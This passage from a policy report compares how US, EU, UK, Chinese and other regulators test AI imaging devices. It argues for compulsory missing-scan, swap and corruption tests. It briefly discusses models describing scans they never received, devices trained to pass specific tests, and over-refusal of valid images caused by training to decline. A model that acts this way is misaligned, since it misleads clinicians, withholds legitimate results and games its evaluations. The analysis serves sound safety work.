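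A related FDA document, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), is already final. It covers plans that let a manufacturer update its AI without a new submission each time. The manufacturer describes the intended changes in advance, along with the tests that each updated version must pass. Retraining can introduce a shortcut that the original model did not have, and a plan that measured only accuracy on ordinary images could miss it.

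### The petition to skip FDA review

In October 2025, Harrison.ai, the company with the investigational report-drafting software, asked the FDA to exempt four types of radiology software (regulations 892.2060 to 892.2090) from the 510(k) process. The American College of Radiology (2026) described the petition's terms in its comments to the FDA. A manufacturer would qualify if it already had a clearance for a device of this general kind, though for triage software the earlier clearance would have to be for triage. The existing special controls would still apply, and the petition proposed several more, including training at each site and a plan to monitor performance after sale.

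The manufacturer would therefore still have had to do the tests, but the FDA would no longer have reviewed them before the device went on sale. The public would also have lost information. The American College of Radiology pointed out that the summaries published with each 510(k) are the main public source on how these devices perform. Its members also worried that the work of checking devices would shift to hospitals, many of which have neither the staff nor the funding for it.

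The FDA received more than 45 comments on the petition, most of them opposed. The Radiological Society of North America (RSNA) was among the opponents. The FDA denied the petition on April 1, 2026. *This Week at FDA* (Al-Faruque, 2026) reports that the agency considered the exemption contrary to the public interest and beyond what the law allowed.

Carey reports in *FDA strikes down radiology AI 510(k) exemption arguments* that the FDA argued that success with one device doesn't show that a manufacturer can develop the next one properly. As an example, the FDA said that over several years it had put on hold every submission it eventually cleared under one product code for computer-aided detection or diagnosis. In each case, its reasons included problems with the performance tests or their results, and many of the manufacturers had previous authorisations for similar software.

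The petition had also argued that radiologists would readily notice changes that made a device less safe, because they look at the same images. The FDA rejected this argument. An individual patient's true diagnosis may become clear only after the software has contributed to a mistake. On a screening mammogram, for example, a doctor often can't tell a correct alarm from a false one without a biopsy.

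This objection is even stronger for a device that ignores its input. It can be right most of the time, so a radiologist checking cases one at a time may see nothing unusual.

The holds also show that FDA reviewers look closely at test methods and can ask for more than the regulations specify. Reviewers may sometimes have asked how a device responds to a missing or damaged image, but the account of the holds isn't detailed enough to confirm this.

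### What the public record shows

Lunde (2026) searched for trials and publications about each of the 1,357 AI devices that the FDA had authorised by December 5, 2025. Only 34 devices (2.5%) were linked to a registered prospective trial, which enrols patients and then follows what happens to them. Twelve had posted results, and three had evidence on outcomes that matter directly to patients, such as death, illness or hospital readmission.

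Prospective trials can help check for shortcuts because they can enrol patients as they arrive, before a treatment such as a chest drain reveals the diagnosis. Lunde's figures suggest that few authorised devices have publicly undergone this kind of check. The true number may be higher than 34, because searching ClinicalTrials.gov and PubMed can miss trials registered elsewhere or published under a different product name. Even a good trial might not show how a device handles a missing scan, because staff would normally make sure the scans arrived.

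In *Regulatory Approval Is Not Enough*, Salih, Díaz and colleagues (2026) examined what manufacturers had published about their tests. They collected 1,105 public summaries of devices authorised from 2021 to 2025 and searched them for evidence on six principles of trustworthy AI. They excluded 586 summaries that contained no relevant evidence and calculated their percentages from the other 519. The right-hand column below gives percentages of all 1,105 summaries, counting the excluded ones as having no evidence.

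| Principle | Examples of accepted evidence | Share of 519 | Share of all 1,105 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robustness | Stress tests, handling of missing data, noise, varied image acquisition | 57.6% | 27.1% |
| Universality | Tests at several institutions or on outside data | 33.5% | 15.7% |
| Fairness | Results for subgroups, steps to reduce bias | 25.0% | 11.8% |
| Explainability | Heat maps, highlighted regions | 3.5% | 1.6% |

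The definition of robustness includes missing data and noise, but a summary needed only one type of accepted evidence to count towards the robustness figure. Salih and colleagues found that most of the robustness evidence concerned repeatability, reproducibility and test–retest reliability, which measure whether a device gives the same result when somebody repeats the measurement. A device could provide this type of evidence while ignoring its input completely. For example, a program that returned a score of 0.5 for every scan would have perfect repeatability.

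The search may also have missed some relevant tests. The researchers first searched for keywords such as "robustness", "bias" and "repeatability", but not "missing", "noise" or "artefact". They did read some summaries that contained none of the keywords, which would have caught some of the tests that the keyword search missed.

Information about confounders is often missing as well. Salih and colleagues cite an earlier review of 692 authorised devices in which 81.6% of the summaries gave no information about patients' ages. Without that information, an outside reader can't tell whether the software could have scored well by estimating age.

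None of this proves that manufacturers skipped the tests. A public summary is a short extract from a confidential submission, and Salih and colleagues warn that missing evidence does not establish non-compliance. The FDA's account of its holds also suggests that much discussion of testing never becomes public. Readers can't tell from the public record how many authorised devices have been through a removal, swap or masking test. The skin-lesion experiments with ink and scale bars are more direct evidence because the researchers ran the software themselves, which was authorised in Europe.

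### Whether any authorised device uses generative AI

The special controls in the table were written when most imaging software returned a score, a mark or an outline. Generative AI, which includes the vision-language models that produce mirages, creates new content, such as the text of a report.

Sources disagree on whether the FDA has authorised any device that uses generative AI. MedTech Dive reports that no device on the market uses it in a regulated way, but Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) reports that on December 23, 2025, the FDA cleared an UpDoc product (K253281) that includes a large language model with a narrow role under a clinician's supervision.

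The disagreement may be partly about definitions. FDA's *Total Product Lifecycle Considerations for Generative AI-Enabled Devices* (2024) counts a device as generative only if generative models are integral to its output or functionality. Innolitics describes UpDoc's product as a conversational layer around a fixed protocol. Someone who regards the protocol as the device could reasonably say that the generative part is not what the FDA cleared. Innolitics' account is the more credible one because it names a product, a date and a clearance number, but it comes from a consultancy, not the FDA.

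Neither account mentions an authorised vision-language model that reads scans. The high mirage rates in earlier sections therefore come from general-purpose and research models and don't measure the failure rate of any FDA-authorised device.

### A risk grid for generative devices

In August 2026, the FDA published a discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, and invited comments until October 19. The paper is neither draft nor final guidance, and it sets no evidence requirements. The law firm Covington notes in *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) that the FDA's 2019 discussion paper on AI devices came several years before the key guidance.

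The paper proposes to judge the risk of a generative function on two axes. One axis measures how independently the function acts, in four levels:

1. It gives information without pointing to an action, such as a score for heart disease risk.
2. It directs the user towards an action, such as going to an emergency department.
3. It takes an action under a clinician's supervision.
4. It acts entirely on its own.

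The other axis measures how serious the consequences of relying on an incorrect output would be. Innolitics gives some of the paper's examples. Advice to use hydrocortisone for poison ivy is low risk, while advice about whether to seek emergency care for chest pain is high risk, even though both are only information. Among autonomous actions, prescribing antibiotics for a confirmed throat infection is less risky than ordering clot-dissolving treatment for a stroke.

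The chatbot from the start of the report, which suggested melanoma without receiving the photograph, would probably rank fairly high. It directs the patient towards an action, and if it had called the mole harmless instead, the patient might have left a cancer untreated. The paper also considers ranking patient-facing functions higher because patients can't check the output. Software that drafts a report for a radiologist to check might rank lower for independence, but a missed tumour would be just as serious.

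Devices placed higher on the grid would need more evidence. Covington points out that the paper does not specify how much evidence each part of the grid would require, or how the grid relates to Classes I to III. A manufacturer of report-drafting software therefore can't tell from the grid which tests it would have to run.

### The ten benchmark elements

The paper's approach to testing before sale draws on how doctors are trained and assessed. A device would first undergo benchmark tests outside the clinic, then what the FDA calls clinical confirmation. The benchmark has ten elements, and the manufacturer would use those that suit the device's purpose and risk. The examples in the table come from Innolitics' summary of the paper's appendix.

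| Element | Examples of what the tests would examine |
|---|---|
| S.1 Recognising emergencies | Time taken to escalate; reassuring the patient too readily |
| S.2 Staying within scope | Attempts to manipulate the device; refusing too often |
| S.3 Calibration, uncertainty and deferral | False confidence about contested or outdated information |
| E.1 Clinical knowledge | Current guidelines, drug interactions |
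| E.2 Gathering information | Follow-up questions; settling on a diagnosis too early |
| E.3 Quantitative analysis | Doses, unit conversions, implausible values |
| E.4 Communication | Patients' understanding, coercive language, overreliance |
| R.1 Robustness, reliability and reproducibility | Repeated runs, rephrased questions, order of inputs, long conversations |
| R.2 Subgroup performance | Demographic groups, dialects, accents, literacy |
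| A.1 Agentic skills | Noticing tool errors; human checks before irreversible actions |

The summary's four examples for robustness all involve text and conversation, or running the same case again. None involves missing or degraded inputs, though the appendix is much longer than the summary and may go further. A model that ignored the scan and answered from the patient's history could pass all four, and its consistency might count in its favour.

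A removal test would fit under several of the other elements. Describing a scan that never arrived is clearly false confidence, which is a safety failure under S.3, although the examples there concern medical knowledge. A device that asked for the missing scan would do well on E.2. The closest match is probably A.1, since a lost image in a chain of programs is often a tool error. Excessive refusal is a failure under S.2, which would discourage manufacturers from passing a removal test with a device that also declined valid scans.

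The FDA reasons that nobody can test a device with open-ended inputs on every possible input, just as nobody tests doctors on every situation they might meet. That is a fair argument for sampling questions and cases, but a poor reason to leave out a missing-image test. A missing image is a single, foreseeable condition that a tester can create by deleting a file.

Under one principle in the paper, the manufacturer would have to test the final device as configured for use, not just the foundation model inside it. This would make any such test more realistic. OpenAI's experience with strict output formats suggests that a foundation model that abstains properly in a developer's tests could stop doing so once a manufacturer adds its own prompt and report template.

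The paper also notes that public benchmarks may have leaked into the training data, may have become too easy to separate good models from one another, and may not represent real patients. A benchmark without these problems can still let a model answer from the text alone. Running the benchmark without its images is an easy way to detect this.

Innolitics reports that the FDA would allow a language model to grade the answers if it was independent of both the manufacturer and the model's developer. In a removal test, a judge model can overcount mirages, as the one in *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* did, so a manufacturer would need to check a sample of even an independent model's grades against human grades before relying on the mirage rate.

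### Clinical confirmation

The paper describes five ways to confirm that a device works in practice. From least to most demanding, they are:

1. Running it on past patients' data.
2. Shadow deployment, in which the device processes current cases but clinicians do not see its output.
3. Conversations with actors trained to play patients.
4. Review of real cases by clinicians.
5. A prospective study.

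Shadow deployment would be the best of these at revealing faults in transit, because the device would receive its images through the hospital's own routers and gateways. But such faults may be too rare for it to catch reliably. If one request in 1,000 loses its image, a shadow deployment of 1,000 cases has a 37% chance of containing no such requests. A tester can instead remove the image from 200 requests and get 200 observations in an afternoon.

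The FDA is also considering whether to accept more uncertainty before a device is sold in return for closer monitoring afterwards. If it does, it would be more important to know which failures a short test can rule out in advance.

*Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026), a commentary from a medical device law practice, says that a manufacturer needs to decide in advance what counts as a pass, but does not explain how to derive that standard for a device whose output varies. Setting the standard is difficult for many generative tasks because several different reports could all be acceptable. It is easier for a missing scan, because the device should report that it has no scan and should not describe one. For a degraded scan, the manufacturer would first have to establish what radiologists can still see in it.

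## What regulators outside the United States ask for

The main device laws of the EU, the UK and China require manufacturers to plan for faults, which include a lost scan. But like the FDA's special controls, these laws do not mention testing with the scan missing. Whether manufacturers run such a test depends on the accompanying guidance and technical standards, and on who checks their work.

### The EU's Medical Device Regulation

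The Medical Device Regulation (MDR) is binding law throughout the EU. Software that informs diagnosis or treatment is generally in Class IIa or higher, so it has to be assessed before sale by a notified body, an independent organisation designated by a national authority.

The MDR requires a clinical evaluation, in which the manufacturer collects and assesses clinical data to show that the device is safe and performs as intended. In 2020 the Medical Device Coordination Group, a committee of national authorities, explained what this means for software (MDCG 2020-1). The manufacturer has to show that the output is medically linked to the condition, that the software produces the output accurately and reliably from its input data, and that the output is clinically useful for the intended patients. Removal and corruption tests would fit under accuracy and reliability, where the guidance mentions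 generalisability and expected data quality but does not prescribe a test for either.

Section 17.1 of the MDR's Annex I comes closer to addressing lost images. It requires manufacturers to reduce, as far as possible, the risks from a "single fault condition" in a device that contains or consists of software. Safety engineers use this term for one abnormal condition at a time, such as a failed component. An image file that arrives empty seems to qualify. If so, a manufacturer whose model writes a normal report from an empty file has a compliance problem, and a removal test is the obvious way to discover it. But the provision doesn't mention input files, so a manufacturer and its notified body could both overlook them.

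Shortcuts are harder to bring under this provision because nothing has broken. The skin-cancer software flagged benign moles because of ink or a scale bar, even though the photographs were sharp and showed the right moles. A notified body could ask for results on marked and unmarked skin, but someone would first have to suspect that ink affects the software's output.

### What the AI Act adds

The EU's AI Act imposes further duties on high-risk systems. An AI device is high-risk if it needs third-party assessment and falls under a product law listed in Section A of the Act's Annex I. The MDR is on that list, as the law firm Taylor Wessing's *Update AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk* explains. Most diagnostic imaging software will therefore count as high-risk.

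Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be as resilient as possible to "errors, faults or inconsistencies" within the system or its environment, particularly those that arise from its interaction with people or other systems. A hospital router that forwards an empty file seems to fit this description. The Act's recitals, which guide interpretation but are not binding, give the example of a mechanism that safely interrupts the system's operation when it encounters an anomaly. For a model that drafts reports, this could mean not producing one when the scan is missing.

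The article's standard, "as resilient as possible", includes no pass mark and no method for measuring resilience. A manufacturer could argue that checking for blank files is enough, even if its model would describe another patient's X-ray as though it belonged to the patient named in the request.

The only altered inputs that Article 15 names are adversarial examples, which are designed to make a model err. For example, an attacker might reverse a model's answer by changing the pixels of an X-ray too slightly for a radiologist to notice. The Act requires measures against such attacks where appropriate. A model could meet this security requirement and still have the faults described in earlier sections, since it might resist small malicious changes because it hardly uses the image.

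Articles 10 and 13 could be more useful for finding shortcuts and fragile models. Article 10 requires manufacturers to use suitably representative data and examine them for possible biases. A manufacturer that did this carefully might notice that most of its COVID-19 films came from one hospital. Article 13 requires the instructions for use to state the accuracy and robustness the manufacturer has tested, along with foreseeable circumstances that could affect them. A manufacturer would find it difficult to write that part honestly without testing its model on degraded images.

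### Two laws and a later deadline

The AI Act's high-risk rules nearly stopped applying directly to medical devices. In March 2026, the European Parliament voted by a large majority to move the MDR from Section A of Annex I to Section B, according to Medical Device Network. Most high-risk requirements do not apply directly to products covered by Section B laws, but the EU must take them into account when it writes further rules under those laws.

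The final agreement in May did not include the move. MedTech Europe's *AI Act deal lands* (2026) criticizes the agreement for exempting industrial AI but not medical devices. The association, which represents manufacturers, wanted them to meet the AI requirements through the MDR alone. Its objection to duplicate paperwork is reasonable, although the Act already lets manufacturers combine the testing and documentation for both laws. Keeping Article 15 is somewhat useful for input faults because the article explicitly mentions interaction with other systems, while the MDR's single-fault provision leaves more to interpretation.

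The agreement also postponed the duties. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules* reports that the resulting law, the Digital Omnibus on AI (Regulation (EU) 2026/1744), has been in force since July 27, 2026. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, stand-alone high-risk systems, in fields such as employment and education, have to comply from December 2, 2027, while AI in products under the laws in Section A, including medical devices, has until August 2, 2028. Software that triages emergency patients may face the earlier date because the Act's list of stand-alone systems includes it.

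The delay is one year for most medical devices. Their original deadline was August 2, 2027, according to a table by FEDIL, Luxembourg's industry federation. A MedTech Europe newsletter mistakenly lists the original deadline as August 2026, which was the date for stand-alone systems.

The Act also exempts high-risk systems that are already on the market when the duties begin, unless their design later changes significantly. This exemption could matter more than the delay. A manufacturer could launch a device in early 2028, leave its design largely unchanged and sell it for years without meeting Article 15, although the MDR would still apply.

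The EU justified the postponement partly on the grounds that standards and guidance were late, according to the law firm CMS. Those standards will probably determine what Article 15 means in practice. A manufacturer that follows a harmonised standard, one that the EU has formally recognised, can presume that it meets the requirements the standard covers. Most manufacturers will run a removal test if the standard includes one, but if it requires only "robustness", they may submit repeatability data, as many did in the FDA summaries that Salih and colleagues examined.

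### The United Kingdom

Great Britain still regulates devices under the Medical Devices Regulations 2002, which implement an older EU directive. These regulations contain much the same duty to control the risks of a single fault, and they don't mention input tests either.

Outside review is less certain in the UK than in the EU. The trade publication HTN's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI recommendations for shared responsibility* reports that manufacturers have declared many AI products Class I, the lowest risk class. The manufacturer of a Class I product generally assesses it itself and registers it with the regulator, the MHRA. A removal test may then happen only if the manufacturer thinks to run one, and nobody else has to review the result before the product is sold.

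HTN also reports on MHRA guidance that software that listens to a consultation is not a medical device under the current framework if it is intended only to transcribe, summarise, draft letters or suggest codes for a clinician to review. For this software, a failed microphone is the equivalent of a missing scan. If the software generated a fictitious consultation from the patient's name and appointment type, the result could be just as misleading, but device law would not have required the supplier to test for it.

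Since 2024, the MHRA has run the AI Airlock, a regulatory sandbox where manufacturers and the regulator try out ways to gather evidence on products that are hard to assess under existing rules. Its pilot included Philips software that drafts the concluding summary of a radiology report. A removal test for that product would withhold the radiologist's findings and check whether the software still wrote a summary. The Airlock would be a good place to develop such a test, but participation is voluntary and the results do not bind other manufacturers.

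The MHRA also set up a National Commission in September 2025 to advise on a new framework. Its call for evidence drew 761 responses, and 73% of respondents disagreed that the current framework is sufficient, according to HTN's *National commission into AI regulation highlights shared accountability, post-market surveillance, innovation* (2026). HTN's later article adds that 61% considered the clinical evidence requirements insufficient. People who want change are more likely to answer a call for evidence, so these percentages don't measure opinion across the health service.

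MHRA's *Independent Commission led by NHS doctors sets out blueprint* (2026) describes the recommendations the commission published on September 10, 2026. The main proposal, which the MHRA compares to a learner driver's L-plates, is to allow a new model into use under close supervision and tight limits, then authorise it more fully once it has demonstrated safety and performance in practice. The commission also wants wider use of sandboxes and stronger powers for the MHRA, including fines.

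The MHRA's announcement mentions no input test. Staged authorisation would help with problems that appear often enough for supervisors to notice, such as a scanner whose images the model reads badly. It is less suited to lost scans, which might not occur during the supervised period, just as they might not during a shadow deployment. The recommendations are advisory, and the government and the MHRA said they would respond separately.

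### China

China's National Medical Products Administration (国家药监局) set the binding requirements for an application in *关于公布医疗器械注册申报资料要求和批准证明文件格式的公告* (2021), which took effect in January 2022. One of its annexes, *医疗器械安全和性能基本原则清单*, is a checklist of safety and performance principles that requires manufacturers to identify known and foreseeable hazards and estimate the risks, including those from foreseeable misuse. Manufacturers should remove a risk through design where possible and otherwise add protection, with alarms where necessary.

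For each principle, the manufacturer states how it showed compliance and which document contains the evidence. A removal test would fit easily into this format, but the checklist applies to all devices, so it describes hazards only in general terms.

China's 2022 guideline on registration review of AI medical devices is the more specific document. Zhou's *Analysis of China’s Guidelines for Registration Review of AI Medical Devices* explains that the guideline focuses on generalisation, meaning whether an algorithm works on new data. The manufacturer has to assess false positives and false negatives, repeatability and reproducibility, robustness, and real-time performance. Zhou does not list stress tests or adversarial tests, but the article is short and largely about intellectual property, so it may have left them out.

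The 2019 review points that preceded the guideline, *深度学习辅助决策医疗器械软件审评要点*, go into more detail. They cover deep-learning software that supports clinical decisions, and several of their provisions could expose the failures in this report's experiments:

- The manufacturer analyses how much performance depends on the scanner, its settings, the mix of disease and the features of the lesion.
- Clinical trials take place at hospitals other than the main sources of training data, spread over as wide an area as possible.
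- The application compares the algorithm's results across all the settings in which the manufacturer tested it.
- A trial can report the share of data that the software could use, which might show how often it rejects a scan.

The analysis of scanners and settings is the most useful of these for detecting shortcuts. A pneumonia model that recognised the hospital would probably show large differences in performance between machines, and the manufacturer would have to explain them.

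The 2019 text also allows third-party test databases to contain "an appropriate proportion" of adversarial samples for testing robustness, provided this is ethical. It does not require these samples, and it defines neither them nor robustness. It also doesn't call for tests with an absent, blank or swapped image.

Developers often enlarge a dataset by rotating, flipping or filtering its images. The 2019 text advises against doing this to a test set and forbids it in the third-party databases, because the data should reflect real patients. This rule is sensible for estimating ordinary accuracy, but it could complicate corruption tests, which also use altered copies of images. A manufacturer would need to present a corruption test as a separate experiment.

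The databases must also stay closed to manufacturers, contain far more cases than any single test uses, and have some of their data replaced regularly. If a closed database contained degraded images, a manufacturer could not easily train its device for those particular faults.

Chinese guidelines of this type are not law. A later one, *人工智能辅助检测医疗器械（软件）临床评价注册审查指导原则* (2023), covers the clinical evaluation of detection software in Class III, China's highest risk class. It states that the authorities do not enforce it as a regulation. Manufacturers can use another method if they justify it in detail and supply the evidence, but they probably have good reason to follow the guideline, since the reviewers use it too.

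*人工智能医疗器械性能评价通用方法专家共识(2023)* (2023), an expert consensus led by Zhejiang University, reviews general methods for testing AI devices and sampling the test data. The consultancy Cisema describes a national standard that defines terms for algorithms, datasets and quality characteristics. Shared definitions would make it harder to present repeatability as robustness, but they don't require anyone to run a test.

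### South Korea and international principles

South Korea's Ministry of Food and Drug Safety published a guideline on generative AI medical devices in January 2025, more than a year before the FDA's discussion paper. It explains which generative products count as devices and what a manufacturer should submit for approval. A removal test would fit naturally in the guideline, which covers the kind of software that produces mirages, but it is unclear whether the guideline calls for one. The guideline is not binding. The law behind it is the Digital Medical Products Act, most of which also took effect in January 2025.

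The International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF), whose members include the American, European, British, Chinese and Korean regulators, published ten brief, voluntary principles of good machine learning practice in January 2025. Two of them are that training data should be independent of test data and that testing should show how the device performs in clinically relevant conditions.

The principles build on a 2021 document by the American, Canadian and British regulators, which explains these two points in more detail. It says that to keep the datasets independent, developers should consider patients, data acquisition and site as possible links between them. It also says they should consider measurement inputs and potential confounders when they plan tests. Following this advice closely would have exposed the hospital shortcut in the pneumonia model. The principles leave developers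 to decide whether "clinically relevant conditions" include a lost or blurred scan.

The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), which writes many of the technical standards for medical equipment, has been developing standards for testing AI-enabled medical devices (IEC 63450) and evaluating their performance (IEC 63521). Regulators in several countries recognise IEC standards, so including a removal test in either one could reach more manufacturers than changing any single country's guidance.

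### Comparison

| Jurisdiction | Text | Binding? | Tests or conditions named |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU | MDR | Yes | Control of risks from a single fault; no input test |
| EU | AI Act, Article 15 | Yes, for most AI devices from August 2028 | Resilience to errors and faults; measures against adversarial examples; no missing-input test |
| EU | MDCG 2020-1 | No | Generalisability and expected data quality, with no set method |
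| UK | Medical Devices Regulations 2002 | Yes | Control of risks from a single fault; no input test |
| UK | National Commission's recommendations | No | Staged authorisation; no input test in the MHRA's announcement |
| China | Application requirements and checklist | Yes | Control of foreseeable hazards, in general terms |
| China | 2022 guideline, as Zhou describes it | No | False results, repeatability, robustness, real-time performance |
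| China | 2019 review points | No | Robustness; effects of scanner and settings; optional adversarial samples |
| South Korea | 2025 guideline on generative AI | No | Unclear |
| International | IMDRF principles | No | Performance in clinically relevant conditions |

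## Should the tests be compulsory, and what would the rule say

No binding rule in the United States, the EU, the UK or China names a missing-scan test, so a device gets one only if its manufacturer or a reviewer thinks of it. The case for making tests compulsory is stronger for some of them than for others.

### The case for a requirement

Ordinary accuracy studies can't show whether a device uses its input. Liao, Deng and Ren (2026), in *Auditing Evidence Use in Medical LLM Diagnosis*, found the same problem in language models that diagnose from written case notes. They split each case into separate items, such as a symptom or a travel history, hid different combinations of them, and measured how a model's preference among the possible diagnoses changed. The five models ranked differently by accuracy than by how strongly they relied on evidence for the correct diagnosis. Five models are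 too few to estimate how closely accuracy and this reliance are related, but a reviewer who compared only accuracy would have missed the difference.

The tests also add little time or expense. Suppose a manufacturer runs 300 requests without an image, then runs 300 questions three times each, once with the original image and once with each of two replacements. At ten seconds each, these 1,200 runs take under three and a half hours. The main expense is labelled images, which the manufacturer already has from its accuracy study.

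Buyers are in a worse position to do this work. A hospital may not be able to send test images to a closed product before paying for it. The hospital also needs labelled images matched by machine and view, and every other buyer would have to repeat the test. Vaidya (2026) reports in *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* that groups representing healthcare providers are lobbying the FDA to hold developers responsible for generative devices, arguing that developers are best equipped to evaluate them.

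### Precedents in other devices

A flat line on a heart monitor can mean that the heart has stopped or that an electrode has come off. IEC 60601-2-27, an international standard for ECG monitors, therefore requires the monitor to alert staff to a disconnected lead. ISO 80601-2-61 requires pulse oximeters, which estimate blood oxygen by shining light through the skin, to indicate when the signal is too poor to trust the displayed value, for example because the patient is moving.

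A corruption test already exists for software that detects heartbeats and abnormal rhythms. The American standard ANSI/AAMI EC57 uses a public set of heart tracings to which researchers added measured amounts of noise. The signal-to-noise ratio falls in steps from 24 decibels to −6, where the noise is stronger than the signal. Because the original tracings were clean, the tester knows where every heartbeat is, even where noise hides it. The standard mainly sets out how to test and report results, and it does not set a pass mark for accuracy in noise.

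Laboratory medicine has equivalents of both the removal test and the corruption test. The guideline CLSI EP17 defines the limit of blank, the highest reading that a sample containing none of the substance is likely to give. If blank readings follow a normal distribution, the limit is

$$\text{mean of the blanks}+1.645\times\text{their standard deviation},$$

and 95% of blank readings fall below it. For interference, CLSI EP07 has the tester divide a sample, add a substance such as haemoglobin to one part and compare the two results. This is the same paired design as adding noise to a copy of a scan.

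These precedents strongly support removal and corruption tests, although the correct response to a blank input differs. A blank blood sample should give a reading near zero, but an imaging device given a blank image should report that it has no scan, not that the patient has no disease.

They give weaker support to swap tests. A monitor can detect a loose electrode electrically, but nothing physical distinguishes the right patient's chest X-ray from another patient's. The closest laboratory equivalent is a mislabelled tube, which laboratories guard against by checking identities rather than testing the analyser. The better argument for swap tests is that they measure whether the answer depends on what the image shows, which matters even if no hospital ever mixes up two patients.

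### What a pass would prove

A device can pass every test in this report and still reason badly. In a study by Liao and colleagues, medical reviewers examined 130 combinations of evidence that had strongly affected the models' preferences and judged 11 of them medically invalid or shortcut-like. In some, the absence of recent travel made a model favour asthma or Guillain-Barré syndrome, a nerve disorder. Measuring each item separately would have found none of the 11, and measuring pairs would have found four. The full audit, which measured up to three items at a time, found all 11 only because the reviewers' sample came from that audit, and it may have missed others.

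A removal test is cruder still, because it hides the whole image. A rule should therefore treat a pass as a minimum and forbid manufacturers from advertising it as proof that a device reads scans correctly. A failure is much more informative, because a device that describes a scan it never received has a defect the manufacturer needs to fix, however well it performs on valid scans.

Manufacturers will also train their devices for whatever the rule tests. This hardly matters for blank images, because the rule is meant to make devices decline them. It matters more if the manufacturer then presents the result as evidence about other invalid images, because in *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, training on blanks did little to reduce mirages on wrong images. Opposite-answer swaps are harder to exploit, because a device can do well on unfamiliar, properly matched films only by responding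 to the finding or something correlated with it. Part of the corruption and unrelated-image tests should stay secret, and an outside body could hold that part. According to Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), the FDA is already considering whether independent third parties could run benchmarks and maintain the datasets for generative devices.

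The most serious practical objection is probably that compulsory tests could encourage over-cautious devices. Training to decline also made the models in that study refuse more valid images, and a manufacturer under pressure to pass could accept a high rate of such refusals. Its device would still do well on a test that used only invalid inputs. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) raises a similar concern about devices that advise patients to seek care, which can cause harm by escalating too much or too little. The remedy is to limit both how often a device answers invalid inputs and how often it declines valid ones.

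### Burden, hospital checks and changing technology

Under US law, the FDA may request only the information it needs to decide whether a device is substantially equivalent to its predicate, and must consider the least burdensome way of providing it. The agency repeats its commitment to "least burdensome approaches" in its discussion paper on generative devices (Crowell & Moring, *FDA Seeks Input for Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices*, 2026).

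This principle is not a strong objection to removal and swap tests, because they provide information that accuracy studies can't and no easier method is available. It is a stronger objection to compulsory region masking, which needs an outline for every image and can give ambiguous results.

Innolitics would shift most of the burden from premarket studies to monitoring after launch. It argues that a premarket study covers one version of a device and one set of patients, at a cost that can bankrupt a company, whereas monitoring catches failures nobody could have predicted. This is a reasonable argument about large clinical studies, but a lost image is easy to predict, and testing for it takes hours. The FDA may not accept the shift anyway, since Lenz reports that its device centre has been reluctant to do so in the past, despite guidance that allows it.

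Hospitals could instead check images before sending them to the device. This is the best solution for blank files, and a rule should let a manufacturer pass the blank-image condition with a simple file check built into the product. But a file check can't detect whether a device ignores a valid scan, and it wouldn't reject another patient's chest X-ray if the file's labels were wrong. The American College of Radiology (ACR) has stressed the importance of local acceptance testing, in which a hospital tries a product on its own systems before relying on it. This would catch faults in the hospital's routers and gateways, which a manufacturer can't test in advance. It would complement the manufacturer's test but not replace it, particularly at hospitals without specialist staff.

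Fixed rules can also become outdated. None of the nine commercial models that Gurram and colleagues tested in 2026 reported a finding on a grey rectangle, so every product might soon pass a compulsory blank-image test. Keeping the test would take little effort, and it would still catch a product whose prompt or report template led the model to report findings it would not otherwise report. Details such as noise levels and image formats will become outdated sooner, so they belong in a document that experts can revise, while the rule itself describes the required behaviour.

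### Who wants what

The FDA's discussion paper drew more than 500 comments, according to RAPS's *GenAI*. The positions below are about regulation in general, so they only suggest how each group would respond to a compulsory input test.

Device manufacturers mostly want the FDA to use the powers it already has. Al-Faruque (2025), in *Stakeholders disagree over FDA's regulatory approach to generative AI*, reports that the trade association AdvaMed considers the agency's existing tools sufficient, while the American College of Radiology wants it to update its pathways. RAPS reports that AdvaMed also warned against a "one-size-fits-all approach" in its comments on the FDA's 2025 draft guidance. AdvaMed and MDMA, another manufacturers' association, asked the FDA to revise that draft comprehensively. MedTech Dive found that, in response to an earlier FDA request about monitoring devices in use,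 manufacturers opposed new requirements and patients favoured stronger reporting.

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, whose members include device manufacturers and health systems, supports rigorous testing but wants industry and standards bodies to help write the standards. It prefers tests of specific tasks to broad claims of competence, and wants those tests to show where a system is and isn't reliable. A missing-image test fits that description well. The Chamber also worries about grids and categories that turn a small difference in how the FDA describes a device into a large difference in obligations.

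Some companies don't see rules as a burden. The trade group CTA told the FDA in an earlier letter that the lack of standard evaluation methods makes it harder for providers and insurers to adopt generative tools. In MedTech Dive, a lawyer who advises the industry says that until the FDA clarifies what it needs, companies are focusing on products that avoid its review, because none wants to be the first to go through it. A short, specific test would reduce that uncertainty slightly.

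The American Medical Association calls for risk-based oversight by the FDA. According to Targeted News Service, the American College of Radiology's comment on the discussion paper urges clinical monitoring and risk controls that depend on context.

### Whether the FDA has the authority

The FDA says its discussion paper does not address whether the ideas in it fit the agency's existing legal powers. Arnold & Porter considers it an open question whether Congress would need to act. Lenz thinks the premarket proposals appear to fit existing processes, while the controls after sale may need new authority. A removal test before sale is less likely to need new authority, because it would add one more performance test to those the special controls for radiology software already require.

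Law360's *FDA 'Competency' Take On AI Regs Sparks Legal Concerns* reports that some lawyers doubt the FDA has authority over devices that can perform a doctor's duties. RAPS reports that at an advisory meeting, some of the agency's advisers questioned whether it should be involved with generative AI at all, because the agency does not regulate the practice of medicine. These doubts apply more to assessing a device as if it were a doctor than to an input test. Requiring a device to report that its scan is missing is much like requiring a pulse oximeter to report a poor signal.

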